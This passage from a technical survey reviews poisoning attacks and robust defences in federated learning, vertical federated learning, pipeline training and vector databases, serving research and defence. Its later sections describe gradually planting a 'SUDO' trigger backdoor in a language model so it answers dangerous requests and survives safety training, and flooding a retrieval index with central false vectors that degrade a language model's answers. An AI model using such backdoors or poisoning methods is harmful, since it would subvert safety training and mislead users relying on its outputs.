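| ProDiGy | 66.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% |

ProDiGy was the only rule that withstood the subtle attack, but it had the lowest accuracy without an attack and did worse than the plain mean against the crude sign-flip attack. Ergisi and colleagues attribute the sign-flip result to the spread of honest gradients, some of which were farther from each other than from a malicious one. A larger test, with 100 contributors and naturally varied handwriting, showed the same pattern. ProDiGy kept 87.5% accuracy under the subtle attack, while no other rule exceeded 23%. Under the sign flip,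 it reached 79.2%, compared with 87.3% for the plain mean.

ProDiGy has no proof of robustness and works best with an accurate count of attackers. Its developers did not search for attacks designed to defeat it, leaving that to future work. Colluding attackers could presumably raise their dissimilarity score by varying their vectors slightly. The score penalises vectors that lie close together, so it may also penalise honest prototypes, which the training loss pulls towards a common point.

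Truncated-quadratic aggregation addresses the remaining pull of outliers in centred clipping. Wang and colleagues show that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising a loss that keeps growing with distance, so distant vectors continue to bias the result. Their loss stops growing at the radius:

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } |x| \le \tau \\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } |x| > \tau \end{cases}$$

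In practice, the server averages only the vectors within a radius $\tau$ of the current estimate, moves the estimate and repeats. With the seven values, a starting point of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, the result is 1.0 instead of 1.2. The theoretically justified radius depends on the share of attackers and on the mean and variance of the honest vectors, so the server uses medians to estimate that mean and variance.

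Wang and colleagues tested the rule against six attacks on handwritten digits, with 20 contributors and half of the data sorted by class. With seven attackers, its worst accuracy was 91.5%. The worst results for Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping were 65%, 58%, 32% and 10%. On CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 25 contributors and milder sorting, the new rule's worst result was 68%, and the next best was the geometric median's 53%. The paper's summary column lists the trimmed mean's worst result as 62%, but the same table reports 47% for it under one of the attacks.

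The advantage comes from attacks with large false vectors. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the new rule did slightly worse on the digits than centred clipping's equivalent (91.5% compared with 94.3%), because the false vectors lay inside the radius. Both rules also have the same proven value of $\kappa$, which is 1 when 10% of contributors are malicious and about 14 when 30% are. At 30%, the guarantee therefore allows a squared error about 14 times the honest variance.

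Neither paper compares ProDiGy with truncated-quadratic aggregation, and their results for the A Little Is Enough attack differ sharply. The older rules stayed above 89% in Wang and colleagues' digit tests but scored only 11% to 26% in Ergisi and colleagues' test on unevenly distributed photographs. The tests used different datasets and degrees of sorting, and Ergisi and colleagues tuned the size of the attack against each defence, so it is too early to rank the two new rules.

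### The cost of misjudging the number of attackers

Several of these rules need a number that nobody knows. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule designed for $\hat f$ attackers can fail without limit when the true number $f$ is larger. When $\hat f$ is at least $f$, they show that $\kappa$ must be at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

Each extra attacker that the designer allows for therefore increases the worst-case error, even if that attacker does not exist.

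In one test of the trimmed mean, a server and 16 contributors trained on CIFAR-10 while four attackers sent random noise. With moderately uneven data, accuracy was 74.2% when the server assumed four attackers, 24.0% when it assumed three and 72.5% when it assumed seven. Overestimating the number of attackers therefore reduced accuracy much less than underestimating it. With very uneven data, however, assuming seven attackers instead of four reduced accuracy from 54.6% to 43.7%. With no attackers, assuming seven reduced accuracy by about a third, from 65.6% to 43.4%.

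Truncated-quadratic aggregation seems less sensitive to the assumed number of malicious contributors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, always assuming that almost half were malicious gave about the same accuracy as using the true number, though their theory still predicts a larger worst-case error under that assumption.

### Filtering without a server

In a peer network, each peer can apply a robust rule only to the vectors that its neighbours send. Even if 10% of all peers are malicious, three of one peer's five neighbours may be, and a median will fail for that peer. It then sends a corrupted vector to its neighbours. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) concludes that what matters is the attackers' weight in each honest peer's average, not their share of the whole network.

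Removing the server also lowers the highest attainable breakdown point, because a malicious peer can send a different vector to each neighbour instead of a single vector to the server. In a fully connected network, the limit falls from one half to one third.

In a sparse network, robust averaging can discard honest values even when no one is attacking. Suppose two tightly linked groups of hospitals have a single connection between them, and every hospital in one group holds the value 0 while every hospital in the other holds 1. The hospital at the first group's end of the connection receives a single 1 among many 0s, and a median discards it. The same happens in reverse at the other end, so the groups never learn from each other.

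A single attacker with a link to each group makes it impossible to guarantee agreement on the correct mean, as He and colleagues prove. Suppose the members of the first group all hold 0. They receive messages that appear to come from a group holding 0 over one link and from a group holding 1 over the other. If the real second group holds 0 and the attacker is imitating a group that holds 1, the correct mean is 0. If the real second group holds 1 and the attacker is imitating a group that holds 0, the correct mean is 0.5. The first group receives the same messages in both cases, so any method must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. This is true for groups of any size.

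In He and colleagues' ClippedGossip method, each peer clips its neighbours' vectors to within a set distance of its own before averaging. A peer at 1.0 with neighbours at 0.9, 1.1 and 9 would move to 3.0 under plain averaging, but only to 1.125 with equal weights and a clipping radius of 0.5. He and colleagues prove that honest peers get closer to their common mean if their network is well enough connected relative to the weight of malicious neighbours. In simulations, ClippedGossip consistently brought peers closer to agreement than medians and trimmed means did.

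Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, object that ClippedGossip relies on information that peers cannot obtain. They propose a general form of robust gossip. Each peer $i$ computes the differences between its vector $x_i$ and its neighbours' vectors, combines them with a robust sum $F$, and takes a small step:

$$x_i^{+} = x_i - \eta\, F\big((w_{ij},\, x_i - x_j)_{j \in n(i)}\big)$$

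Here $n(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a link and $\eta$ sets the step size. Robustly averaging the neighbours' vectors themselves would bias the estimate in a sparse network, because a peer's neighbours may not represent the whole network.

The guarantee depends on three quantities. Let $b$ be the largest total weight of malicious neighbours around any honest peer, $\mu$ the algebraic connectivity of the honest network (a number that is higher when no group is easy to cut off), and $\rho$ a constant that is smaller for better versions of $F$. After one step, with a suitably small $\eta$, the honest peers' average squared distance from their original mean is at most

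$$1 - \eta\,(\mu - 2\rho b)$$

times what it was before. The step is thus certain to help only if $\mu$ exceeds $2\rho b$.

For a practical version of $F$ with $\rho = 2$, the condition is $\mu > 4b$. If ten honest peers are all connected to one another and every link has weight 1, $\mu$ is 10 and the guarantee covers two malicious neighbours per peer. Connecting the same ten peers in a ring reduces $\mu$ to 0.38, which is too low to cover even one. Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no method can offer a general guarantee when malicious weight is too high relative to connectivity, so a better filter cannot fully make up for a poorly connected network.

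Repeating the step brings the honest peers into agreement but can move the point they agree on. With ten fully connected honest peers and one malicious neighbour each, a single step reduces the average squared error to at most 40% of its starting value. But over many steps, the honest peers' mean could drift by a squared distance of up to about three times their original variance. A server avoids this build-up within a round because it combines all the vectors at once.

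### From gradients to embeddings

ProDiGy, truncated-quadratic aggregation, the estimates of the effect of misjudging $f$ and the two gossip methods all come from work on gradients, model updates or model weights. None of the experiments in that work used prototypes. The closest evidence comes from two systems that had a server. FedPD's angle check did not stop BAPFL, and in the other system the median blocked an attack on shared item embeddings until 1% of users were malicious.

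The bounds on a single averaging step hold for any vectors, so they also apply to embeddings. The accuracy figures do not carry over, because a false prototype affects an honest model only through its training loss or its nearest-prototype labels. Robust gossip also requires every honest peer to have its own vector to compare with its neighbours'. A peer with no examples of a class has no prototype for it. For a rare class, the network of honest peers with a prototype may therefore be too sparse for the guarantee to hold, even if the full network is not.

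All of these rules also assume that the contributors' embedding spaces are aligned. Suppose five contributors use the toy network from the beginning, which gives the embedding (3, 1), and two use an equally good network that outputs the same numbers in reverse order, (1, 3). A median returns (3, 1) and discards two honest contributors because of their architecture. If many different networks take part, honest vectors may be so scattered that almost any false vector fits among them.

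## What can a malicious party do when embeddings are joined instead of averaged?

Robust averaging compares vectors that should roughly agree. In vertical federated learning, the embeddings describe different features and are joined rather than averaged, so a false one reaches the classifier unchanged. In all the experiments, a central party holds the labels. A peer that collects other peers' embeddings to train its own classifier is in the same position, so the weakness would carry over to networks without a server, although the measured success rates may not.

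### One training step

Suppose the insurer picks a past client whose correct risk score is 3 and asks its two suppliers, the wearable-device firm and the clinic, for their embeddings of that client. The wearable firm's model computes (2, 1) from activity data, and the clinic's computes (3, 1) from medical records. The insurer joins them into (2, 1, 3, 1). The insurer's model then multiplies these numbers by 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and adds the results. The predicted score is 2.5, which is 0.5 too low.

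The insurer then adjusts its weights and sends each supplier the slopes of the loss for that supplier's numbers. With half the squared error as the loss, the wearable firm receives (−0.25, 0.25) and the clinic (−0.25, −0.25). Each supplier changes its own layers to move its embedding against these slopes. In general, with $N$ suppliers, the prediction is

$$\hat y = T(E_1 \oplus E_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus E_N)$$

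where $E_i$ is the embedding from supplier $i$, $\oplus$ means joining end to end and $T$ is the label holder's model.

Suppose the insurer rejects applicants who score above 2, including this client, who scores 2.5. If the wearable firm sends (2, 5) instead of (2, 1), the score drops to 0.5 and the insurer accepts the client. The clinic's numbers add 2 to the score in both cases, so they do not offset the false ones. When all embeddings have the same length, each of the $N$ suppliers controls $1/N$ of the model's input, both in training and in use. That is half of the input with two suppliers and 6.25% with sixteen.

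A median can't filter out the wearable firm's contribution, because it would have to compare activity data with medical data. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still tested adapted versions of robust rules in this arrangement, which it calls split learning, with one attacker among four suppliers. Against one backdoor on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean cut the attack success rate only from 76% to 57%, and a variant of Krum cut it to 48%. On another set of photographs, the two rules reduced normal accuracy from 71% to 54% and 47% respectively.

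Removing a suspected supplier is also hard. Every prediction needs every supplier, so excluding one usually means rebuilding the system, as Zhao and colleagues point out. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial example of this dependence, in which a bank pays a payment company for each transaction it asks about and needs the answer while the customer waits.

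### The usual backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants its trigger pattern to make the insurer's model predict "low risk". The attacker doesn't hold the labels, so it must first find training records labelled "low risk". Most attacks start from one or a few records whose label the attacker already knows and look for similar ones. Some compare the gradients that the label holder returns, and others compare the attacker's own embeddings, which cluster by class as training proceeds. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients were informative only early in training and the embeddings only later.

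The attacker then adds its pattern to the embeddings of the records it has found. In VILLAIN, a widely tested attack from 2023, the pattern is two positive numbers followed by two negative ones. The labels on these records are still correct, but the insurer's model can reduce its error by relying on the pattern, because the pattern keeps appearing with the label "low risk". Once the system is in use, the attacker adds the same pattern to the embedding of a high-risk applicant.

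Unlike a backdoor attacker in prototype sharing, an attacker here needs no separate access to the victim's inputs, because it supplies part of them. It can also put the trigger in its raw data, such as a white square in an image, but the trigger must then survive the attacker's own layers. *HASSLE* (2025) attributes part of VILLAIN's effectiveness to placing the trigger directly in the embedding. Zhao and colleagues' tests on satellite images, with two to sixteen suppliers, also suggest that this placement makes the attack more effective.

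### Attacking only after training

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, showed that an attacker can skip the planting stage. It follows the protocol throughout training and merely records its own embeddings. Using one labelled example per class, it groups the recorded embeddings into clusters and finds the centre $\bar e_t$ of the target class. To change a prediction, it replaces its honest embedding with

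$$\tilde e = \eta\,\bar e_t + \delta$$

The factor $\eta$ amplifies the vector so that the honest suppliers' embeddings do not outweigh it, and $\delta$ is random noise that keeps the false vectors from being identical. Liu and colleagues recommend an $\eta$ slightly larger than the number of honest suppliers per attacker, which is a little over 3 when one of four suppliers is malicious. The attack's success usually fell when $\eta$ was more than twice that ratio.

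With four suppliers, this attack succeeded 85% to 94% of the time on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, three trigger-based attacks succeeded only 8% to 9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. On Criteo, a set of advertising records, all four attacks reached almost 100%. The claim that this attack does 2 to 50 times better therefore applies only to the image datasets. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of photographs, its success rate fell as suppliers were added, from 100% with one to 54% with 32.

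The attacker correctly labelled just 21% of its CIFAR-10 records, but it only needs a usable centre for the target class. Liu and colleagues call the method a backdoor, though the attacker hides no rule in the model. The method exploits a normally trained classifier, so checking the training data would not reveal it.

### Attackers who cooperate

*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attackers more control. Ten clients each held a part of every image, and five were attackers connected by a private network. The attackers exchanged their parts of the images, and each trained a generative model to learn what the target class looks like. They voted on which records to poison and divided the trigger among themselves. They also replaced their real features on those records with generated ones that were harder to recognise,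 which made the label holder's model rely more on the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 67% for VILLAIN and 36% for BadVFL. Lee and colleagues had extended both of these to five attackers with voting and divided triggers, so the difference doesn't come simply from having more attackers. In a version where each attacker planted its own small trigger, removing the vote cut success on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 34%, because the attackers often marked different records and left the trigger incomplete. Adding attackers or links between them generally raised success.

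The attackers infer labels without using the returned gradients, so adding noise to those gradients barely reduced their success rate, from 94% to 90%, while VILLAIN's fell from 67% to 2%. The noise also reduced normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least ten percentage points. However, the attack requires some labelled data. On this dataset, the attackers started with 350 labelled examples, about 14% of them from the target class.

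### BVBench and the level of chance

Published success rates for the VILLAIN attack vary widely. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, it succeeded 92% of the time in tests by Shui, Jin and colleagues (*ProtoGuard-SL*, 2026), 76% in tests by Dou and colleagues, 67% in tests by Lee and colleagues, and 8% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The studies used different networks, trigger sizes and numbers of attackers, and all of them simulated suppliers by cutting up ordinary photographs.

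BVBench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues introduced in August 2026, tests nine attacks and eight defences under common conditions, using the same networks and training method for all attacks on a given dataset. It includes CIFAR-10 for reference and five datasets whose features divide naturally between parties. VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark was 10%.

Zhao and colleagues do not give the baseline needed to interpret their scores. Each score is the share of trigger-carrying records that the model assigns to the target class, averaged over all true classes, including the target itself. A trigger with no effect would therefore score 1 divided by the number of classes, on average over the possible targets. One attack, BAEVFL, scored 5.56% on a dataset with 18 classes and 33.33% on one with three, exactly chance in both cases.

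The table gives attack success rates for four of the nine attacks. The asterisk distinguishes two attacks that share the name BadVFL.

| Dataset | Suppliers | Classes | Chance | BackSplitVFL | LMP | BadVFL* | VILLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 10.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 57.2% | 10.0% |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 25.0% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 26.2% | 15.1% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
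| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 20.0% | 98.8% | 58.3% | 73.6% | 26.3% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 40.9% |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 50.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 55.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong across datasets. The success rate of BadVFL*, for example, ranges from 6.8% to 99.2%. The lowest rate is almost no better than chance, and the highest comes from a dataset where an ineffective trigger would already score 50%.

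BackSplitVFL does not fit the conclusion. It exceeded 72% on every dataset, even on Satellite, where the attacker controlled one sixteenth of the model's input. Its 82% on NUSWIDE overstates the attack's effect because it includes records that were already in the target class. If all of those records stayed there, the attack redirected about 64% of the others.

Several attacks also damaged the model's normal performance, which an insurer would notice. On KUHAR, VILLAIN reduced normal accuracy, with every class weighted equally, from 62.9 to 12.4, and four other attacks reduced it to around 40. BackSplitVFL reduced it by only 2.3 points on KUHAR but by 9.5 on Satellite.

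### How much the attacker has to know

The stronger argument for scepticism is that a supplier may lack the knowledge these attacks need. Every attack in the benchmark needs labelled examples of the target class or other information about the task, and BackSplitVFL needs several labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no existing attack is feasible without such knowledge.

Liu and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to have a few labelled examples, because the parties often share samples before training and an attacker could buy others. What the attacker knows depends on the contract. A payment company that works with a bank on fraud detection knows the task and probably knows of some fraudulent transactions, while a wearable firm might receive only a list of identifiers.

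How much the attacker knows may explain another discrepancy. Liu and colleagues tested what appears to be BackSplitVFL, under the name BASL, with one labelled example per class. It succeeded 9% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% in BVBench. The number of suppliers also differed (four compared with two), but BackSplitVFL's result on Satellite suggests that this is not the main reason.

Zhao and colleagues describe how an attacker without task knowledge might group its training records into clusters, plant a separate trigger for each, and learn what each trigger does by watching how the finished system responds. Current attacks are poorly suited to this, because the triggers interfere with one another. When BackSplitVFL targeted all four Satellite classes at once, it succeeded every time on the largest class and failed completely on the others.

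An attacker can't choose when the label holder stops training, and this timing can matter as much to the attack's success as what the attacker knows. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% between one pass through the training data and the next, then returned to 100% two passes later.

Effective attacks were also easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues scored each embedding by its largest coordinate and measured how well this separated malicious embeddings from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result approached 1 for effective attacks and was 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that mostly failed. BackSplitVFL caps its trigger at the largest value found among clean embeddings, but that value is so rare that a simple threshold exposes the trigger. The attackers had not adapted to this check, so a subtler version might be harder to detect.

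BVBench may understate what an attacker could achieve, because its attack settings came from the original papers or from tuning on CIFAR-10 and were then kept for the other datasets. It also covers only neural networks, while *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen et al., 2024) notes that tree-based models suit simple tabular data.

### Defences under the same test

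Zhao and colleagues require a defence to preserve normal accuracy, block the attacker's chosen answer, and restore the correct one. The last requirement matters to the insurer because a blocked attack may still leave it with a wrong decision.

The table shows results for four of the eight defences on two datasets, averaged over the attacks. "Recovered" is the model's accuracy on records that carry a trigger. VFLIP and VFLMonitor are designed to identify and repair suspicious embeddings, and GBD is designed to detect backdoors while the system is in use. Gradient noise alters the gradients that the label holder sends back.

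| Defence | Vehicle: normal | Vehicle: attack success | Vehicle: recovered | NUSWIDE: normal | NUSWIDE: attack success | NUSWIDE: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 73.7% | 35.7 | 78.1 | 82.8% | 49.4 |
| VFLIP | 22.4 | 33.6% | 21.3 | 41.9 | 50.0% | 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 62.5 | 29.0% | 31.8 | 76.7 | 60.1% | 73.2 |
| GBD | 81.1 | 37.6% | 32.1 | 74.0 | 71.8% | 47.9 |
| Gradient noise | 82.7 | 57.2% | 53.7 | 75.9 | 54.4% | 71.6 |

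VFLIP reduced attack success to about chance on both datasets, but only by ruining the classifier. Its NUSWIDE figures match those of a model that gives every record the same label. GBD did much better on Vehicle, where it brought attack success close to chance while lowering normal accuracy by 2.6 points, although the classifier still mislabelled most attacked records.

Zhao and colleagues write that no defence restores correct predictions, but on NUSWIDE, VFLMonitor and gradient noise both came within five points of their normal accuracy. Neither result held across datasets. On PTB-XL, for instance, gradient noise cut normal accuracy from 41.9 to 14.2.

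According to the benchmark, the defences also have two practical problems. The four designed for vertical federated learning all need reference embeddings known to be clean, but a label holder can't be sure of having these if a supplier has been malicious from the start. Some defences also depend on settings that the label holder can't tune without knowing the attack. VFLMonitor compares the classes that each supplier's embedding points to, and its balance between missed attacks and false alarms shifts sharply with the number of classes it considers. The right amount of gradient noise varies between datasets.

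### Filtering records instead of suppliers

Two defences from 2026 that BVBench doesn't include instead use robust statistics to compare the joined embeddings of many records, most of which should be clean even if one supplier is malicious.

SecureSplit compresses the joined embeddings to two dimensions, then expands them again in a way that exaggerates small differences. It takes the coordinate-wise median over all records, sets a radius around it that contains at least half of them, and widens the radius when the embeddings vary little. The label holder trains only on records within that radius. When Dou and colleagues tested it with 1% of embeddings poisoned, SecureSplit reduced the success rate of five attacks on four image datasets to between 2% and 9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. One of these attacks, designed against SecureSplit, succeeded 14% of the time when three of eight suppliers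 were malicious.

ProtoGuard-SL also uses the labels. It takes the median embedding of each class as a prototype, then describes every record by its cosine similarity to all the prototypes. Records whose similarities are unusual for their class rank low, and the label holder discards them. Shui and colleagues report success rates of 3% to 8% for three attacks on two image datasets and a set of bank-marketing records.

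These results need independent confirmation, especially since Zhihao Dou worked on both defences. At Shui and colleagues' default threshold, ProtoGuard-SL's formula discards about half of the records in each class, yet accuracy was usually higher than with no defence. They also report accuracy of up to 85% on CIFAR-10 with plain, fully connected networks, whereas BVBench's deeper image networks reached 76% without an attack.

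Both filters work during training, so an attacker who sends honest embeddings until training ends would pass them. ProtoGuard-SL also could not run on new applicants without changes, because it needs their labels.

### Checks while the system is in use

Liu and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack. The label holder records the length of each supplier's longest embedding late in training and replaces any longer one that arrives afterwards. This cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.1% on MNIST, but only from 85% to 36% on CIFAR-10 and from 89% to 63% on CINIC-10. Honest embeddings of complex images vary more in length, so more false ones pass the check. An attacker who knew of the check could presumably keep its embeddings just below the limit.

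Huang and colleagues studied a supplier that behaves honestly in training and later alters its model and data to spoil predictions. The attack reduced accuracy by 34% on average, and three detectors based on the statistics of embeddings did little better than guessing. They propose auditing the supplier's computation. The supplier installs a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose work the supplier cannot alter. This environment and an outside coordinator recompute the embedding for a secret random sample of queries, and the label holder compares the result with what the supplier sent.

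If a supplier tampers with a share $K$ of its answers, the chance that $m$ random checks catch at least one is

$$1 - (1 - K)^m$$

Huang and colleagues report a detection probability of 99.99% once a supplier tampers with more than 5.4% of its answers, which by this formula takes about 166 checks. Those checks would have only a 15% chance of catching a supplier that altered one answer in a thousand. A wearable firm that wants to help a few chosen applicants would therefore be much harder to catch than one that spoils predictions on a large scale.

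The audit confirms that the supplier used its registered data and model. It would catch a pattern added to an embedding at the last moment, but not false data the supplier registered from the beginning.

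## What can false vectors do in distributed training and in a shared search index?

In vertical federated learning, a false embedding goes directly to one classifier, whereas in pipeline training a false activation passes through the layers on every later machine before an error is computed.

### How one false activation spreads

Suppose machine A should send (3, 1) to machine B, which sends its result to machine C. B and C each output the sum of the two numbers they receive, followed by the first minus the second. B should then send (4, 2) and C should send (6, 2). If A sends (3, 1.5) instead, B sends (4.5, 1.5) and C sends (6, 3). The distance from the correct vector is 0.5 for A, 0.71 for B and 1 for C. A check that flags distances above 0.9 would pass A, the source of the error, and flag C, which computed correctly.

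A false activation also harms earlier stages, because every stage then trains on gradients computed from it, whereas a false gradient reaches only the earlier stages. When Dolatabadi and colleagues let some machines send all-zero activations unchecked, the model's loss on unseen text ended at 11.76 instead of 3.82.

Large runs keep several copies of each stage on different machines, but each copy processes different text, so their activations should differ and a median can't replace them. Robust aggregation can protect only the separate step in which the copies average their weight gradients. Repeating every computation on a second machine would catch all the attacks but halve the training speed.

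### SENTINEL step by step

Dolatabadi and colleagues instead use the trusted nodes between stages as verifiers. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations it receives:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_{t,r}$$

Here $h_{t,r}$ is the activation from copy $r$ at step $t$, $d$ is the number of copies, and $\beta$ is 0.9, so the newest step has a weight of one tenth. The verifier leaves suspect activations out of the average. It keeps a similar average for gradients, with $\beta$ at 0.8.

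It then measures how far each new vector is from the running average in four ways: the mean absolute difference, the Euclidean distance after rescaling, the share of coordinates whose sign differs, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the vectors through random projections. A vector that fails any of the four tests counts as a violation.

The verifier sets its limits from the quartiles of recent honest distances. Suppose the median is 1.0 and the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, a gap of 0.2. With the conventional multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any distance that differs from the median by 0.3 or more, so it also flags vectors suspiciously close to the average. It adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

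A machine is banned after five violations, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A machine that exceeds the limit a hundredfold is banned at once. The verifier signals later verifiers to ignore the affected batch so that they don't blame honest machines further along. During the backward pass, it replaces the affected gradients with their running average so that training can continue.

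### What the tests found

Most tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each. The table gives results for several attacks. F1 combines the two columns before it and is high only if both are high.

| Model and machines | Attack | Malicious machines caught | Bans that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 128 | Activations of all zeros | 100% | 100% | 100% |
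| 0.6 billion, 128 | Random sign flips in gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion, 128 | Mixed attacks | 92.3% | 83.7% | 87.8% |
| 0.6 billion, 256 | Noise added to activations | 25.6% | 100% | 40.8% |
| 1.2 billion, 64 | Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 37.5% | 54.5% |
| 4 billion, 176 | Mixed attacks on activations | 68.6% | 94.9% | 79.6% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues claim F1 scores consistently above 90% in their introduction and above 85% in their conclusion, but some scores in the table fall short of both figures. In the test with delayed activations, most of the banned machines were honest.

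The better argument for SENTINEL is that the attacks it misses do little harm. The paper proves that undetected interference can move the trained model away from a good solution only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. Under attack, the 4-billion-parameter model finished with a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. The undetected sign flips did real harm to the smaller model, raising its loss from 3.82 to between 3.94 and 3.99, but its training came nowhere near collapse.

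When the verifier compared activations only with the current step's average instead of the running average, 77% of its bans hit honest machines and the loss rose to 6.25. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker that kept its own running average and drifted slowly away from it, and SENTINEL caught every such machine. Coordinated attacks were harder to handle, and false alarms increased significantly once more than 60% of the malicious machines acted at the same time.

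### What SENTINEL takes for granted

The design assumes trusted verifiers, honest machines in the first and last stages, and an opening period in which every machine is honest. In most tests, that period lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps.

It also needs an honest majority at every stage. If the verifier flags more than half of a stage's machines at once, it attributes this to a change in the data and clears them all. The tests fixed the malicious share at each stage, usually at 25% or 37.5%, but an open system would have less control over it. If 32 of 128 machines were malicious and the system assigned all 128 at random to 16 stages of eight, at least one stage would lack an honest majority more than 80% of the time.

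Larger stages reduce this risk. With 100 machines in each of the 16 stages, Dolatabadi and colleagues' formula gives at least a 99% probability that every stage has an honest majority, provided that no more than about 31% of all machines are malicious. An attacker could exceed that share by creating false identities.

The verifiers are the main obstacle to using SENTINEL among peers with no server. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's coordinator to run them, and leave volunteer verifiers to future work. All eight authors work at Pluralis Research, which develops decentralised training methods, so an independent test would be valuable.

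### A backdoor in the middle of the pipeline

SENTINEL targets attacks that disrupt training, and its developers list backdoors among the threats it does not address. A backdoor can work without raising the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted one from a single machine that held the second of four stages and saw neither the model's input text nor its output text.

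The attacker started with a copy of the same public 1-billion-parameter model. It trained only its own stage to make the model answer dangerous requests that ended with the word "SUDO", and recorded how the stage's weights changed. Later, while the group trained the shared model on conversations about finance, the attacker added one tenth of that change to its layers every 25 steps until it had added the whole change.

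The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests that contained the trigger, compared with 20% for a model trained without the attack. The loss on financial text hardly changed. The backdoor still worked in more than 60% of cases after further safety training, although the same training removed a backdoor that the attacker had added all at once.

Nobody has reported testing this attack against SENTINEL. Its running average is designed to adapt to slow shifts, so it might follow these gradual changes. However, Ersoy and colleagues used one machine per stage. With eight copies of each stage, seven honest machines would produce activations alongside the attacker's, and the attacker's altered weights might not spread to those machines. The attacker needs no server and only has to know the starting model and which layers it will hold.

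### Why an index that accepts bare vectors is easy to mislead

In a shared index, a false vector affects what users find rather than how a model trains. Suppose an index of health advice stores a page on asthma at (1, 0) and a page on diabetes at (0, 1), and ranks pages by cosine similarity. A question about asthma has the vector (2, 1). Its similarity to the asthma page is 0.89 and to the diabetes page 0.45, so the asthma page ranks first.

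An attacker who can submit any vector with any text could attach an advertisement for a fake cure to (2, 1), giving it the maximum similarity of 1 to the question. Even without knowing the question, the attacker could choose (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.95 to both this question and a diabetes question at (1, 2), and the advertisement would come first in the results for both.

The middle is an even better position in the hundreds of dimensions that real embeddings have. If $n$ entries are independent draws from a distribution with total variance $V$, and $c$ is their average, then

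$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = 2V, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - c\rVert^2 = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)V$$

The average squared distance between two entries is therefore about twice the average squared distance from an entry to the centre. When the variance is spread over many dimensions, individual distances stay close to these averages, so an entry is usually closer to the centre than to any other entry. Real documents almost never lie at the centre, so an attacker can place a false vector there.

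### The Black-Hole Attack

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this property. The attacker divides the stored vectors into thousands of clusters and places false vectors near the centre of each, because a single central point doesn't suit a collection that covers many topics. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

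In the main experiment, the attacker could copy the whole database and add false entries equal to 1% of its size. The table shows the range of results across three embedding models with exact search.

| Text collection | Queries with a false entry in the top ten | Share of top-ten places held by false entries |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90–94% | 68–77% |
| Natural Questions | 70–80% | 47–58% |
| MS MARCO | 46–72% | 30–55% |

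The headline figure of 94.4% is the highest value in the middle column, where a single false entry in tenth place counts as a success. The last column shows the more serious effect. A language model that relied on the poisoned results also gave worse answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, its score fell from 51.8 to 37.0.

MS MARCO has about 9 million passages, so the attacker would have to add about 90,000 entries to reach one per cent. A limit on entries per contributor would make this attack harder unless the attacker could create enough false identities.

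Without copying the database, an attacker could collect questions from public datasets, compute their embeddings with the same model, cluster them, and use the cluster centres as false entries. These entries filled more than 30% of top-ten places in 10 of 14 collections, and in several of them the method worked better than copying the database. It worked poorly where questions and documents had very similar embeddings. On a collection of 138 million documents, it put a false entry in the top ten for 90% of queries.

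Two kinds of statistical defence had serious weaknesses. Recentring the vectors reduced the false share on HotpotQA to 1.7%, but the search then found only 59% of the entries it should have returned. Filtering out entries with unusually many neighbours cut the false share from 77% to 7% when the attacker had copied the database, but only from 93% to 92% when the attack was based on public questions.

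All these tests used a central index. Existing products appear to offer little protection. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) reports that none of the major vector databases it surveyed checks the statistical distribution of incoming vectors or verifies where stored ones came from.

### Recomputing the vector from the content

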